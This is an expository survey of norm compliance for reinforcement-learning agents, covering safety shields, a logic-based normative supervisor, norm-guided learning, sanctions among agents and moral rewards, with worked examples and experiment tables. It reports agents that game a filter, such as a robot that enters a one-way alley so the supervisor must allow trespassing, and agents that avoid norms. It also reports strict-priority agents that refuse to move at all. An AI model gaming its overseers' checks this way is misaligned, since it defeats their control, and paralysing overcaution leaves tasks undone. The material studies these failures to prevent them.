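In safe reinforcement learning, shields filter an agent's actions. According to Neufeld, software builds a shield in advance from a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The model lets the shield block an action that is harmless now but leads to trouble later.

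Suppose an alley leads from the street to a side gate of the garden. The alley is one-way, and vehicles may not stop in it. The robot can reach the door this way in 5 steps, for a return of 5. The first two steps are in the alley, and the third takes the robot through the gate.

One way to build a shield is to work backwards. On the last square of the alley, the robot can only enter the garden, reverse or stop. Each of these breaks a rule, so the software marks that square as unsafe. The only lawful move from the previous square leads to the marked one, so the software marks the previous square too. It repeats this until it finds no more squares to mark. The shield then removes every action that could lead to a marked square, including the turn into the alley. Some shields allow a small probability of reaching an unsafe state, because otherwise an agent in a risky environment might have no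 actions left.

Neufeld considers temporal logic well suited to simple safety rules but less so to legal or ethical norms, which have exceptions and depend on definitions. Someone has to translate the norms, exceptions and definitions into formulas by hand, and may make mistakes. A basic shield also gives no guidance to a robot that is already in the alley, since every action there is unsafe.

### How the normative supervisor checks an action

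The normative supervisor uses a logic made for norms, called defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. (Other filters work from moral reasons instead of norms.) In its original form, the supervisor does the following at every step:

1. It translates the labels of the present state, such as "street blocked", into facts.
2. It combines these facts with the norms, written as rules.
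3. It adds rules stating that the robot can take only one action at a time, so that an obligation to take one action forbids all the others.
4. It runs a theorem prover, a program called SPINdle, to derive what is obligatory or forbidden. An action counts as permitted if the prover cannot show that it is forbidden.
5. It removes the forbidden actions, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

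The supervisor needs labels for the current state but no model of where each action leads. The proof is also quick, taking time proportional to the size of the set of facts and rules.

The logic has three types of rule. A strict rule, such as "turning right counts as proceeding", has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. A defeater can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion of its own, which makes it suitable for expressing permissions.

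Three rules are enough to show how an exception works. Here ⇒ marks a defeasible obligation and ⇝ marks a defeater.

| Norm | Rule |
|---|---|
| Do not enter the garden | ⇒ ¬enter |
| You may enter if the street is blocked | blocked ⇝ enter |
| Do not enter if the dog is loose | dog ⇒ ¬enter |

The designer also specifies that the dog rule is stronger than the exception. If the street is open, only the first rule applies, and the prover derives that entering is forbidden. If the street is blocked, the exception defeats the first rule, so the prover can no longer derive that entering is forbidden, and the supervisor leaves that action on the list. If the dog is also loose, the dog rule defeats the exception, and entering is forbidden again.

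The designer has to write the exception as a defeater. If it were a defeasible obligation, blocked ⇒ enter, ranked above the ban, the robot would be obliged to enter the garden whenever the street was blocked. Under the one-action rule, it could then do nothing else, not even wait for the street to clear.

In the restraining bolt, overlapping exceptions can add up to a net reward. The supervisor avoids this problem because two exceptions that both apply have the same effect as one.

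### When every action breaks a norm

On the last square of the alley, the prover finds that all the robot's actions are forbidden. The supervisor then counts how many applicable rules each action breaks and keeps the actions that break the fewest. Entering the garden, reversing and stopping each break one rule, so it keeps all three. If the gate opened onto a flower bed protected by a separate rule, entering would break two rules, and the supervisor would keep only reversing and stopping.

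Counting treats all norms as equally important. The designer may think that trespassing is far worse than stopping in an alley, but the priority relation cannot express this here because it only decides between rules with opposite conclusions, such as "enter" and "do not enter". "Do not enter" and "do not stop" don't contradict each other, but the robot cannot obey both while also obeying the one-way rule.

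### The limit of checking one step at a time

Suppose the designer uses online compliance checking, which means adding the supervisor after the robot has learned its policy without any norms. From the starting square, the robot's Q-values are 7 for the garden, 5 for the alley and 3 for the street. The supervisor rules out the garden, so the robot turns into the alley, which is permitted. At the end of the alley, each of its three options breaks one norm. The robot takes the one with the highest Q-value and enters the garden, so it trespasses even though the supervisor has checked every step.

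If reversing in the alley were allowed, the robot would obey the norms but never deliver. The supervisor would make it back away from the gate, but filtering its actions wouldn't change the Q-values it had learned. One square back, those values would still favour the gate, so the robot would go forward again and shuttle between the two squares for ever.

With the filter running during training, the robot learns the values of the actions the filter lets it take. If reversing is allowed, it learns that the alley only wastes steps and chooses the street. But if the alley is one-way, the robot learns to enter it deliberately, because the supervisor will then have to let it trespass in the garden. At that point, trespassing is no worse than the robot's other options, and nothing lowers the return of 5.

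A filter can avoid this trap if it has a model of the environment. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate, before the agent acts, which actions to allow in each state to keep the expected cost of violations low. The calculation includes later violations, and the agent can pursue its task using the allowed actions. But this requires a full MDP, which a learning agent usually lacks.

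### Norm-guided reinforcement learning

Neufeld's alternative, norm-guided reinforcement learning, has the agent learn about later violations from experience. The supervisor leaves every action available during training. It checks the action the agent has chosen and gives a separate reward of −1 if the prover can show that the action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one set of Q-values for the task and another for the norms.

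In the one-way alley, every action on the last square now brings a punishment. Q-learning passes the punishment back to the start of the route, where the alley gets a norm value of −1 and the street gets 0. The robot can then avoid the alley even though turning into it is permitted. This method determines when to punish for any set of norms that the logic can express, without anyone having to list the forbidden situations by hand.

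The agent can combine its two sets of Q-values either by adding them, with a weight on the norms, or by giving the norms strict priority.

Neufeld also claims that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. The theorem behind this claim covers only the norms. Multiplying every punishment by ten multiplies each policy's norm return by ten, so the same policies still have the highest norm return. The size of the punishment therefore makes no difference if the norms have strict priority.

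With a weighted sum, the size of the punishment does matter. When the punishment is 1, a weight of 5 keeps the robot out of the garden. If the designer cuts the punishment to 0.1 and keeps the weight, the short route scores 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 against 3 for the street, and the robot trespasses. The weight would have to be more than 40 to keep it out. The theorem therefore replaces the problem of choosing a penalty with that of choosing a weight. The experiments used only a punishment of 1, so they did not test whether its size matters.

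### The Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with 11 food pellets and one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. Pac-Man gains 500 points for eating all the food, loses 500 if the ghost catches him, and loses 1 per step. A power pellet scares the ghost for a while, and Pac-Man gains 200 points if he eats it while it is scared.

The only obligation was to be benevolent. A chain of definitions linked this to the game. Moving onto a scared ghost's square counted as eating the ghost, eating the ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person counted as not being benevolent. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor filtering their actions.

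| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Filtering the finished policy prevented every violation but made the agent play badly, probably because it had learned to chase the scared ghost and the filter stopped it at the last step. With norm-guided training, the agent played well but still ate a ghost in about one in seven games. With both methods together, it ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it swallowed the power pellet. The weighted sum and strict priority gave identical results.

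They did not in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the game instead of storing them in a table. With strict priority, Pac-Man stayed on his starting square, where he could not violate any norm. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler) describes the same danger for a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because any trip carries some risk.

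The agent with a weighted sum did play, and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent trained only on the task ate 43 with the filter and 1,669 without it. Some violations remained with the filter, probably because Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two scared ghosts and had to eat one. Norm-guided training could teach the agent to avoid such traps, but the difference between 34 and 43 is too small to show that it did. Combining norm-guided training with the filter reduced the number of ghosts eaten to 21.

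In the doctoral thesis *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) concludes from a wider range of tests that both methods are effective but flawed and work best together. The filter catches violations that the agent has not learned to avoid, and training makes the agent less likely to reach a state with no good actions for the filter to allow.

### Changing the norms after training

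A filter can adopt a new norm immediately, because the norm is a line in its rules. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, the filtered agent ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones.

The norm-guided agent had to train again, and at first it still avoided both ghosts. One of its features was the number of nearby ghosts of any colour, so it could not distinguish ghosts it was allowed to eat from those it was not. After the designer replaced this feature with a separate one for each ghost, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. Even correct punishments from the supervisor can teach the agent nothing useful if the agent's input omits a distinction that the norm depends on.

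### Telling bad violations from worse ones

A punishment of −1 for any forbidden action treats all violations alike, so a contrary-to-duty obligation has no effect when every action breaks a norm. The pacifist merchant, for example, has to surrender its goods if attacked in a dangerous area. After norm-guided training, it avoided the second dangerous area, as it should. But in the first area, which it could not avoid, it fought the bandits, because fighting brought the same punishment as surrendering and let it keep its goods.

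A later version of norm-guided learning also records how many norms each action breaks. The agent first keeps the actions with the best norm value, narrows these to the ones that break the fewest norms at this step, and picks the one with the highest task value. Fighting in a dangerous area breaks two norms and surrendering breaks one, so the merchant surrenders.

The order of these comparisons matters. On another map, the merchant had to either enter a second dangerous area or take a detour through two others. It entered the second area, breaking the norm once to avoid breaking it twice later. A filter that checked only the next step would have forbidden this and forced it to take the detour.

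### Speed and explanations

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, even though each proof is quick. But the result depends only on the action and the labels that the norms mention, so software can compute every result in advance and store it in a table. For 10 labels, the table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries for each action. In the merchant game, building the table took about half a second, and using it cut training time by over 99%.

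Using a separate reasoner also makes decisions easier to inspect. When a filtered robot breaks a norm, the supervisor can record the facts, the rules and the robot's alternatives. A norm-guided robot's Q-values show only that an action is expected to lead to violations, not which norms would be violated. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) build a supervisor on a different kind of reasoner, which connects to software that explains its conclusions. Their supervisor can remove actions, punish them or do both.

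### Policy fixes

Norms can also change while an agent is running and has no time to retrain. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) handles this case by repairing the policy while the agent keeps running. When the policy is about to break a norm, a planner produces an emergency plan for the next several steps that avoids violations or, if that is impossible, keeps their penalty as low as it can.

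The planner uses answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a solver searches for one. Here the description covers the actions, their effects and the norms, and a solution is a sequence of actions. Among the plans that deal with the violation, the planner is meant to pick one that changes as few of the policy's decisions as possible, because the policy already works well in other respects.

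Suppose the owner bans the robot from the garden after training. The policy's first move, into the garden, is now a violation. If the planner looks two steps ahead, the alley and the street seem equally good, since neither leads to a violation within two steps. If it looks three steps ahead, it finds that the alley ends in a violation and sends the robot down the street. From there, the robot can return to its old policy, which leads to the door, so the planner replaces only one decision.

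Policy fixes need a model of the environment because the planner has to predict where each action leads and what will be possible from there, while the supervisor only has to classify the actions available now. The model can be abstract, such as a map of streets and gates without the robot's camera images, but someone has to write it and keep it accurate. If the map omits the gate at the end of the alley, the plan will be wrong. Looking further ahead also gives the solver more action sequences to search, so the robot waits longer for an answer.

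*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents that use neural networks by building the fixes directly into the policy. Neufeld and colleagues compared both methods with their own, which adapts the restraining bolt to neural networks. This adaptation was still an open problem in 2025. They tested the methods in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, using one set of norms that forbids eating either ghost and another that permits eating the blue one. They trained the bolt with two common algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and PPO.

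| Method | Violations per game, both ghosts forbidden | Average score | Violations per game, blue ghost permitted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Restraining bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Restraining bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |

Without norms, the agents scored about 1,490 and ate more than 3.6 ghosts per game, so all four methods prevented most violations. The restraining bolt clearly did best when both ghosts were forbidden. With the blue ghost permitted, OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than one version of the bolt and a higher score than the other. The comparison is not entirely even, because Neufeld and colleagues took the figures for the two rival methods from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues and gave their own agents more training. But planning slows each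 training step, and the planning methods handle only maintenance obligations, while the bolt can also enforce deadlines and duties that follow a violation, and it doesn't need a model.

The bolt adapts to a new norm much more slowly. To find suitable penalties for a set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials and trained five policies in each. If each policy needs 20 million training steps, which take about five hours on one processor core, training all 500 policies takes about 2,500 core-hours. A robot that learns of the owner's ban halfway down the street needs a filter or a policy fix until that training is finished.

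## Sanctions from other learning agents

The penalties described so far come from a designer or a program that registers every violation. In a neighbourhood or a market of trading programs, the other agents punish violations. They miss some, and punishing one leaves the punisher worse off. If these agents also learn from reward, how often they punish may change over time.

### A fine the robot usually escapes

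Suppose the neighbours notice one trespass in five and fine the delivery robot f each time they notice. On average the short route returns 7 − 0.2f and the street returns 3, so the fine has to exceed 20 to make the street the better choice. If the neighbours noticed every trespass, a fine above 4 would be enough. In general, the fine has to exceed the gain from the violation divided by the probability that somebody notices it.

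A fine of 25 lowers the garden's average return to 2, but the robot gets 7 on four trips out of five and −18 on the other. Suppose it estimates the garden's return at 2 and corrects a tenth of the error after each trip. Random exploration will eventually produce three unnoticed trespasses in a row, which raise the estimate to about 3.4, and the robot then returns to the garden until the next fine.

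A robot that corrects only a hundredth of the error would need 23 unnoticed trespasses in a row, which has a probability of about 0.6%. But it reacts slowly when the neighbours change their habits. If it has learned that the garden is worth 7 and the neighbours then start watching, it will trespass roughly 160 times before it switches to the street.

### Who pays for enforcement

Now suppose that a second learner guards the garden. Watching a delivery reduces the guard's reward by 1, but the guard always catches a trespassing robot when it watches, and each catch adds 5. On average, the guard therefore gains from watching only if the robot trespasses on more than one in five deliveries. With a fine of 25, the robot gains from trespassing only if the guard watches fewer than 16% of deliveries.

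If the robot always kept to the street, the guard would learn to stop watching, and the robot would then learn to trespass. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the robot trespasses on 20% of deliveries and the guard watches 16% of them. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Doubling the fine halves the guard's rate to 8% but leaves the robot's at 20%, because the robot's rate depends on what the guard earns. If the guard kept the fine of 25 instead of receiving 5, the robot's rate would fall to 4%. Simple learners may circle around such a mixture without settling on it.

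If there are several gardens and one owner's fines teach the robot to stay out of all of them, each owner does best to let another keep watch. This problem is called second-order free-riding, in which the owners obey the norm but don't help enforce it.

People sometimes punish offenders who have done them no harm. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024) call this "altruistic punishment" in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*. A reward learner has no such motive unless somebody adds one. Another remedy is a metanorm, a rule about how to enforce other rules, such as a duty to take turns watching. If watching costs 1, a fine of 5 for shirking is enough to deter it when the other owners catch more than one shirker in five. But the owners then have to watch each other, which also costs something.

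Competition can give agents a motive to report violations. The language-model agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* may benefit when a report removes a rival, but the same motive could lead them to report rivals that have broken no rule.

### Boycotting the defectors

An early experiment with deep reinforcement learning used neither police nor fines. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put five agents in a grid world with apple trees that die if an agent picks too many apples. A rule allowed each agent to take at most three apples at a time. Four agents complied and one took up to five. A detector flagged the defector, and the compliant agents then maximised

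R′ = R − B × (average reward of the flagged agents)

where R is an agent's own reward and B sets the strength of the boycott. The compliant agents thus gained from taking apples that the defector would otherwise have picked.

| Boycott strength B | Apples per compliant agent | Apples for the defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

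When all five agents complied, they averaged 984.7 apples, so breaking the rule increased an agent's harvest at B = 0.5 but not at B = 1. At B = 1, compared with no boycott, the four compliant agents lost about 106 apples in total and the defector lost 172. The compliant agents boycotted despite this loss because the designers had written the boycott into their reward. An agent that respected the quota but ignored the boycott would probably have collected more than the other compliant agents. The experiment included no such agent, so it did not test second-order free-riding.

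In a version with ten agents, eight always complied and Sun and colleagues varied the behaviour of the other two. With B = 2, each of the two earned 728.1 if both complied, and a lone defector earned 481.0. If both defected, each earned 677.8, only about 5 less than it would have earned by complying beside the other defector. Defecting reduced an agent's earnings much less when the other agent also defected, perhaps because the boycott was spread over more agents. The result therefore depends on the assumption that at least 80% of agents comply from the start, and Sun and colleagues do not establish how small that share could be.

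### Learning what the group punishes

Designers supplied the rule in the apple game, but agents can also arrive at a rule through their own interactions, a process called norm emergence. Cordova and colleagues distinguish conventions, such as greeting people with a handshake, from social norms, which create obligations that the group enforces with disapproval or exclusion.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that start with no rule. In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster as its share of the berries rises, so everyone can gain if the group plants only one colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green. Agents take on the colour of the berries they last planted and tend to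 turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to recognise.

Agents can also zap one another. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Every agent uses a public record of who zapped whom, and in what situation, to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would zap the agent in front of it.

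The agent receives a bonus for zapping when the classifier's predicted probability is at least one half, and a penalty twice as large when it is lower. It receives neither if it doesn't zap. The designer has again added a reward for enforcement, this time for punishing what the group already punishes.

This creates a bandwagon effect. Early zaps are partly random and partly a way to compete for berries, but if slightly more of them hit grey agents, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus strengthens it. Free-riding then carries a heavy penalty. Over 20 runs, groups of these agents converged on a single colour more often than groups of ordinary learners and earned more reward. They zapped about as often as the ordinary learners, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gain came from a change in how agents used zapping.

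Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. Once the group punishes agents for planting other colours, an agent that switches to red on its own only gets punished. Sanctions can therefore keep a bad norm in place as firmly as a good one.

A norm can also weaken because agents follow it. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's return rose and then fell unless the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a fixed time. One explanation they offer is that once agents stop free-riding, the record contains no new examples of free-riding being punished, and the classifier stops predicting that the group disapproves of it. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but the agent then cannot learn that the group's norms have changed.

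### How a pointless rule can help

Agents have to learn how to punish as well as whom to punish, and a rule with no purpose of its own can give them practice. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied foragers that had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry. The poison acts after a delay, so agents have trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was also taboo and other agents punished those who ate it.

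Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Returns rose, even though agents lost a source of food and risked punishment for eating it. The second taboo gave agents more chances to learn enforcement, which helped them enforce the useful taboo too. The researchers chose the taboo berries by hand, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule but not how the rule arises. The benefit is also limited to the learning period. Once agents reliably enforce the useful taboo, the pointless one presumably only deprives them of food.

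Among people, a ban can arise without punishment. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed on advice about unwise acts, such as eating poisonous berries. Teachers increasingly shortened their explanations to bare commands, which learners took for rules. By the fourth generation, participants inferred that the act was forbidden and that others would punish it.

### Messages and hints

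Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, tested whether learning agents can also acquire norms from words and gestures. They simulated a pandemic in which 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, move between home, a park, a café and a clinic. A norm bars visibly ill agents from the three public places. When an agent breaks it, others may force it into quarantine, tell it that it risks quarantine, or hint at their disapproval by acting coldly. The learner counts a message as 50% of a possible sanction and a hint as 30%, but a hint also carries an immediate emotional reward or penalty.

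Every society had the same 38% total probability of a response, to keep the amount of feedback equal. One society used only quarantine, while the others used quarantine 20% of the time and a softer response 18% of the time.

| Responses to violations | Infected agents staying at home | Vaccinated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82.4% | 41.0% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 36.7% | 19.8% |
| Quarantine and messages | 95% | 35.3% | 20.8% |
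| Quarantine and emotional signals | 95% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 93.6% | 2.1% |

Tzeng and colleagues say a norm has emerged when 90% of agents follow it, and by that standard staying at home when ill emerged in all four societies with sanctions. Hints improved compliance only slightly. Vaccination, which no norm required, probably contributed more to the large difference in deaths. The ban on going out when ill also covers trips to the clinic, which may have discouraged vaccination in some societies, but this doesn't explain why hints had the opposite effect.

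The results do not yet establish that hints work better than messages, because hints combined an immediate signal with information about future sanctions, while messages provided only the information and emotional signals had only the immediate effect. No society combined explicit messages with an immediate signal. Agents also gave up nothing by responding, and the experimenters set how often they responded, so no agent could free-ride on enforcement.

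### An outside regulator

Sometimes agents should not punish each other. A self-driving car, for example, can hardly retaliate against a reckless one without endangering its passengers. For such cases, the master's thesis *A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework* (Cheang, 2023) adds a separate learner that sets the norm and the fine for all the agents.

Five players take turns consuming a shared resource, which regrows after each round. Growth is fastest when 25,000 units are left and stops when none are. Every 100 turns, the regulator adjusts a limit l on how much a player may take per turn and a multiplier λ for the fine. A player that takes c units, more than the limit, pays

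fine = (c − l)(λ + 1)

The regulator's reward is proportional to the players' total consumption, so it gains by preserving the resource. Each player, however, gains by taking as much as it can before the others do.

If the regulator catches a violation with probability P, each unit above the limit brings an expected net gain of 1 − P(λ + 1). In the experiments P was 1, so any λ above 0 made violations unprofitable. If the regulator caught only one violation in five, λ would have to exceed 4, but Cheang capped it at 3.

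Without a regulator, the players soon exhausted the resource and consumed about 21,000 units per episode. With a regulator, they consumed about 512,000, or 454,000 after fines. Regrowth could have supplied at most about 750,000. Players learned to take roughly the permitted amount, but in some episodes they still emptied the resource.

Players consumed far more when the regulator could act more often. Consumption reached about 610,000 units when the regulator adjusted the norm every 50 turns, but only 272,000 when it did so every 500. Larger fines also helped. Players consumed about 324,000 units with λ fixed at 0.5, which already made violations unprofitable, and 531,000 at λ = 3. Cheang suggests that a heavier fine gives learners a stronger signal.

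A regulator removes second-order free-riding because the players no longer have to enforce anything. The outcome then depends on the regulator's objective and on whether it detects violations, which takes no resources in this model. A regulator that maximises total consumption gets the same reward whether five players share the resource or one takes most of it. Designers can also build fairness into the players, as in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), where the worst-off agents did better than in societies of baseline agents.

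### Ethical embedding for several learners

Cheang's regulator finds its fines by trial and error. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) instead calculate the weight of a moral reward from a model of the environment, as in single-agent ethical embedding. This is harder with several learners because each one's best policy depends on what the others do.

Suppose two robots deliver at the same time. If both cross the garden, together they flatten the hedge, which saves each robot a step and raises the short route's return from 7 to 8. Each entry into the garden reduces a robot's return by w.

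| This robot's route | Return if the other takes the street | Return if the other crosses the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 3 | 3 |
| Garden | 7 − w | 8 − w |

With w = 4.5, a robot whose partner takes the street gets 3 on the street and 2.5 in the garden. Neither robot gains by trespassing alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to keep to the street. Both trespassing is also an equilibrium, because each robot then gets 3.5 and wouldn't gain by returning to the street alone. Which equilibrium the robots learn depends on how they start and explore. Once w exceeds 5, taking the street is the dominant policy: it is better whatever the other robot does, so each robot can learn it without anticipating the other.

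The method first computes an ethical equilibrium, in which every agent puts a shared moral objective ahead of its own task. It then computes weights that combine the two objectives into a single reward, so that the same policies are an equilibrium of the game with that reward. Both steps break the game into one problem per agent. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP with two objectives, for which the single-agent method already exists.

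Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantee ethical learning only for games in which some of the agents can fully achieve the moral objective, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning person while the others walk on. The guarantee does not cover dilemmas in which somebody comes to harm whatever the agents do. The method also assumes that every agent learns from the combined reward, so it offers no protection against a newcomer whose owner has left out the moral part.

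A Nash equilibrium is also a limited safeguard, because it rules out only gains from deviating alone. At w = 4.5, two robots that switched to the garden together would each gain 0.5. A dominant equilibrium rules out this kind of joint gain in the garden example, but not in every game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would do better by abandoning their dominant policies together.

The article's test is a game in which agents of unequal ability gather apples to survive and can put apples into a donation box or take them out. Each agent ran its own Q-learning. With the calculated weights, the agents learned when to donate and when to take, and all survived.

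Like the single-agent version, the exact calculation works only for small problems. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an approximate one that can use neural networks. In a version of the apple game, agents trained this way also learned to keep the whole population alive, but for larger environments the evidence comes from such experiments rather than an exact calculation.

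## Moral rewards in social dilemmas and language models

In most examples so far, a moral term competes with the reward for a task. Some researchers instead reward an agent only for acting morally. They then let it learn alongside selfish agents, or agents with other morals, to see which ones cooperate.

*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes a moral reward as an intrinsic reward, a term from psychology for the motive to do something for its own sake. An extrinsic reward comes from the environment, like the points in a game. The agent calculates an intrinsic reward itself, but it uses a principle that the designer writes, which may or may not take the points into account.

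### Five moral rewards for one game

Suppose two delivery robots from rival companies work the same streets and keep finding each other's lost parcels. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to return the parcel they have found. Each robot starts the round with a payoff of 2. Returning a parcel lowers a robot's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Returning the parcel is "cooperating" and keeping it is "defecting". The table gives this robot's payoff first.

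| This robot | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gets a robot 1 more whatever the other does, so two selfish robots both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In the iterated version, the same two robots play repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

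Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used these payoffs to test five moral rewards. Write r for the agent's own payoff and r′ for the other player's:

- Utilitarian: r + r′
- Norm-based: −ξ for defecting against a player that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
- Equality: 1 − |r − r′| / (r + r′)
- Kindness: ξ for cooperating, otherwise 0
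- Mixed: β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with the kindness reward rescaled to 1

The last three represent virtues. The experiments used ξ = 5 and β = 0.5, which gives the following rewards for a single round. Each cell lists the reward for cooperating, then the reward for defecting. For the norm-based agent, the columns refer to the other player's previous move.

| Reward | Other cooperates | Other defects | Best reply |
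|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | Defect |
| Utilitarian | 6 or 5 | 5 or 4 | Cooperate |
| Norm-based | 0 or −5 | 0 or 0 | Cooperate with a cooperator, otherwise either |
| Equality | 1 or 0.4 | 0.4 or 1 | Do the same as the other |
| Kindness | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 | Cooperate |
| Mixed | 1 or 0.2 | 0.7 or 0.5 | Cooperate |

For a utilitarian robot, cooperating always adds 1 to the total, because the robot that cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 2. The equality reward is the same whether both robots get 3 or both get 2, so it turns the dilemma into a problem of matching the other player. The mixed reward favours cooperating even with a defector as long as β is below 0.625.

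Any positive ξ gives the same best replies here, because the moral reward has replaced the payoff. If the norm-based robot also kept its payoffs, the penalty would change its choice in a single round only if it were more than 1, the gain from defecting.

### Cooperation and exploitation in pairs

Tennant and colleagues let every combination of these agents play 10,000 rounds, with both players using Q-learning, and repeated each pairing 100 times. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, norm-based, kind and mixed agents always cooperated, so the selfish agent exploited them in every run.

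The norm-based agent kept cooperating with the selfish agent, which is surprising because its norm allows it to defect against a defector. Both actions are worth exactly 0 in that situation, since the agent can always avoid later penalties by cooperating with cooperators. All Q-values started at 0 in this experiment, so learning could never separate the two actions. The agent probably kept cooperating only because the program chose cooperation whenever two actions tied. If the program had chosen defection instead, the selfish agent could not have kept exploiting the norm-based one.

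Equality agents defected against the selfish agent in every run. When two of them met, they ended up both defecting half the time. They also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, although cooperating with a cooperator would have made the payoffs more equal. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, because with longer training the equality agents slowly came to cooperate. Within 10,000 rounds, the reward for equality produced less equal payoffs than the other moral rewards.

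The selfish agent behaved better in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. The selfish agent cooperated with most moral agents in over 55% of runs but defected against them in up to 43%, which reduced its own payoff from 5 to 4. This may be because both players act almost at random early in training. Against a random partner, cooperating brings (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average and defecting brings (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

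### Choosing partners in a mixed population

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 agents, in which each agent chose a partner in every episode after seeing everyone's last move. They added four antisocial types with reversed rewards, such as an "anti-utilitarian" that tries to minimise the total payoff and an "aggressive" agent that earns a reward for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In this version of the game, a lone cooperator gets 0 and two defectors get 1 each.

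Cooperation was highest in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, where about 70% of players cooperated by the end. With a norm-based majority, about 60% did, although the norm-based agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which exploited them. The norm-based agents earned the least from the game of all the types.

The agents chose defectors because the norm only forbids defecting against a player that has just cooperated, so an agent paired with a defector cannot break it. An agent that never made mistakes would also avoid penalties with a cooperator. But these agents acted at random 5% of the time, and half of those actions were defections, so each game with a cooperator brought an expected penalty of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125, compared with none for a game with a defector. The agents had no other reward, so this small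 difference was enough to determine their choice. This is norm avoidance, like the robot that blocks the street to earn its exception, except that here the avoidance harms the agent itself, because its partners defect against it.

Selfish agents mostly defected in these populations. The main exception was the population with an equality majority, where they cooperated nearly 40% of the time. An equality agent does best by matching its partner, which may have given selfish agents something to gain from cooperating.

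### Averaging several principles

The mixed agent combines two virtues. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combined three principles for sharing resources and added them to the agent's own reward. After every action, the agent checks how the well-being of the whole group has changed:

- Utilitarianism: has the total risen?
- Maximin: has the worst-off agent gained?
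- Egalitarianism: have the agents' distances from the average shrunk?

Each principle gives a positive signal for an improvement, a negative one for a decline, and a neutral one for no change. The agent adds the average of the three principles' signals to its reward from the environment.

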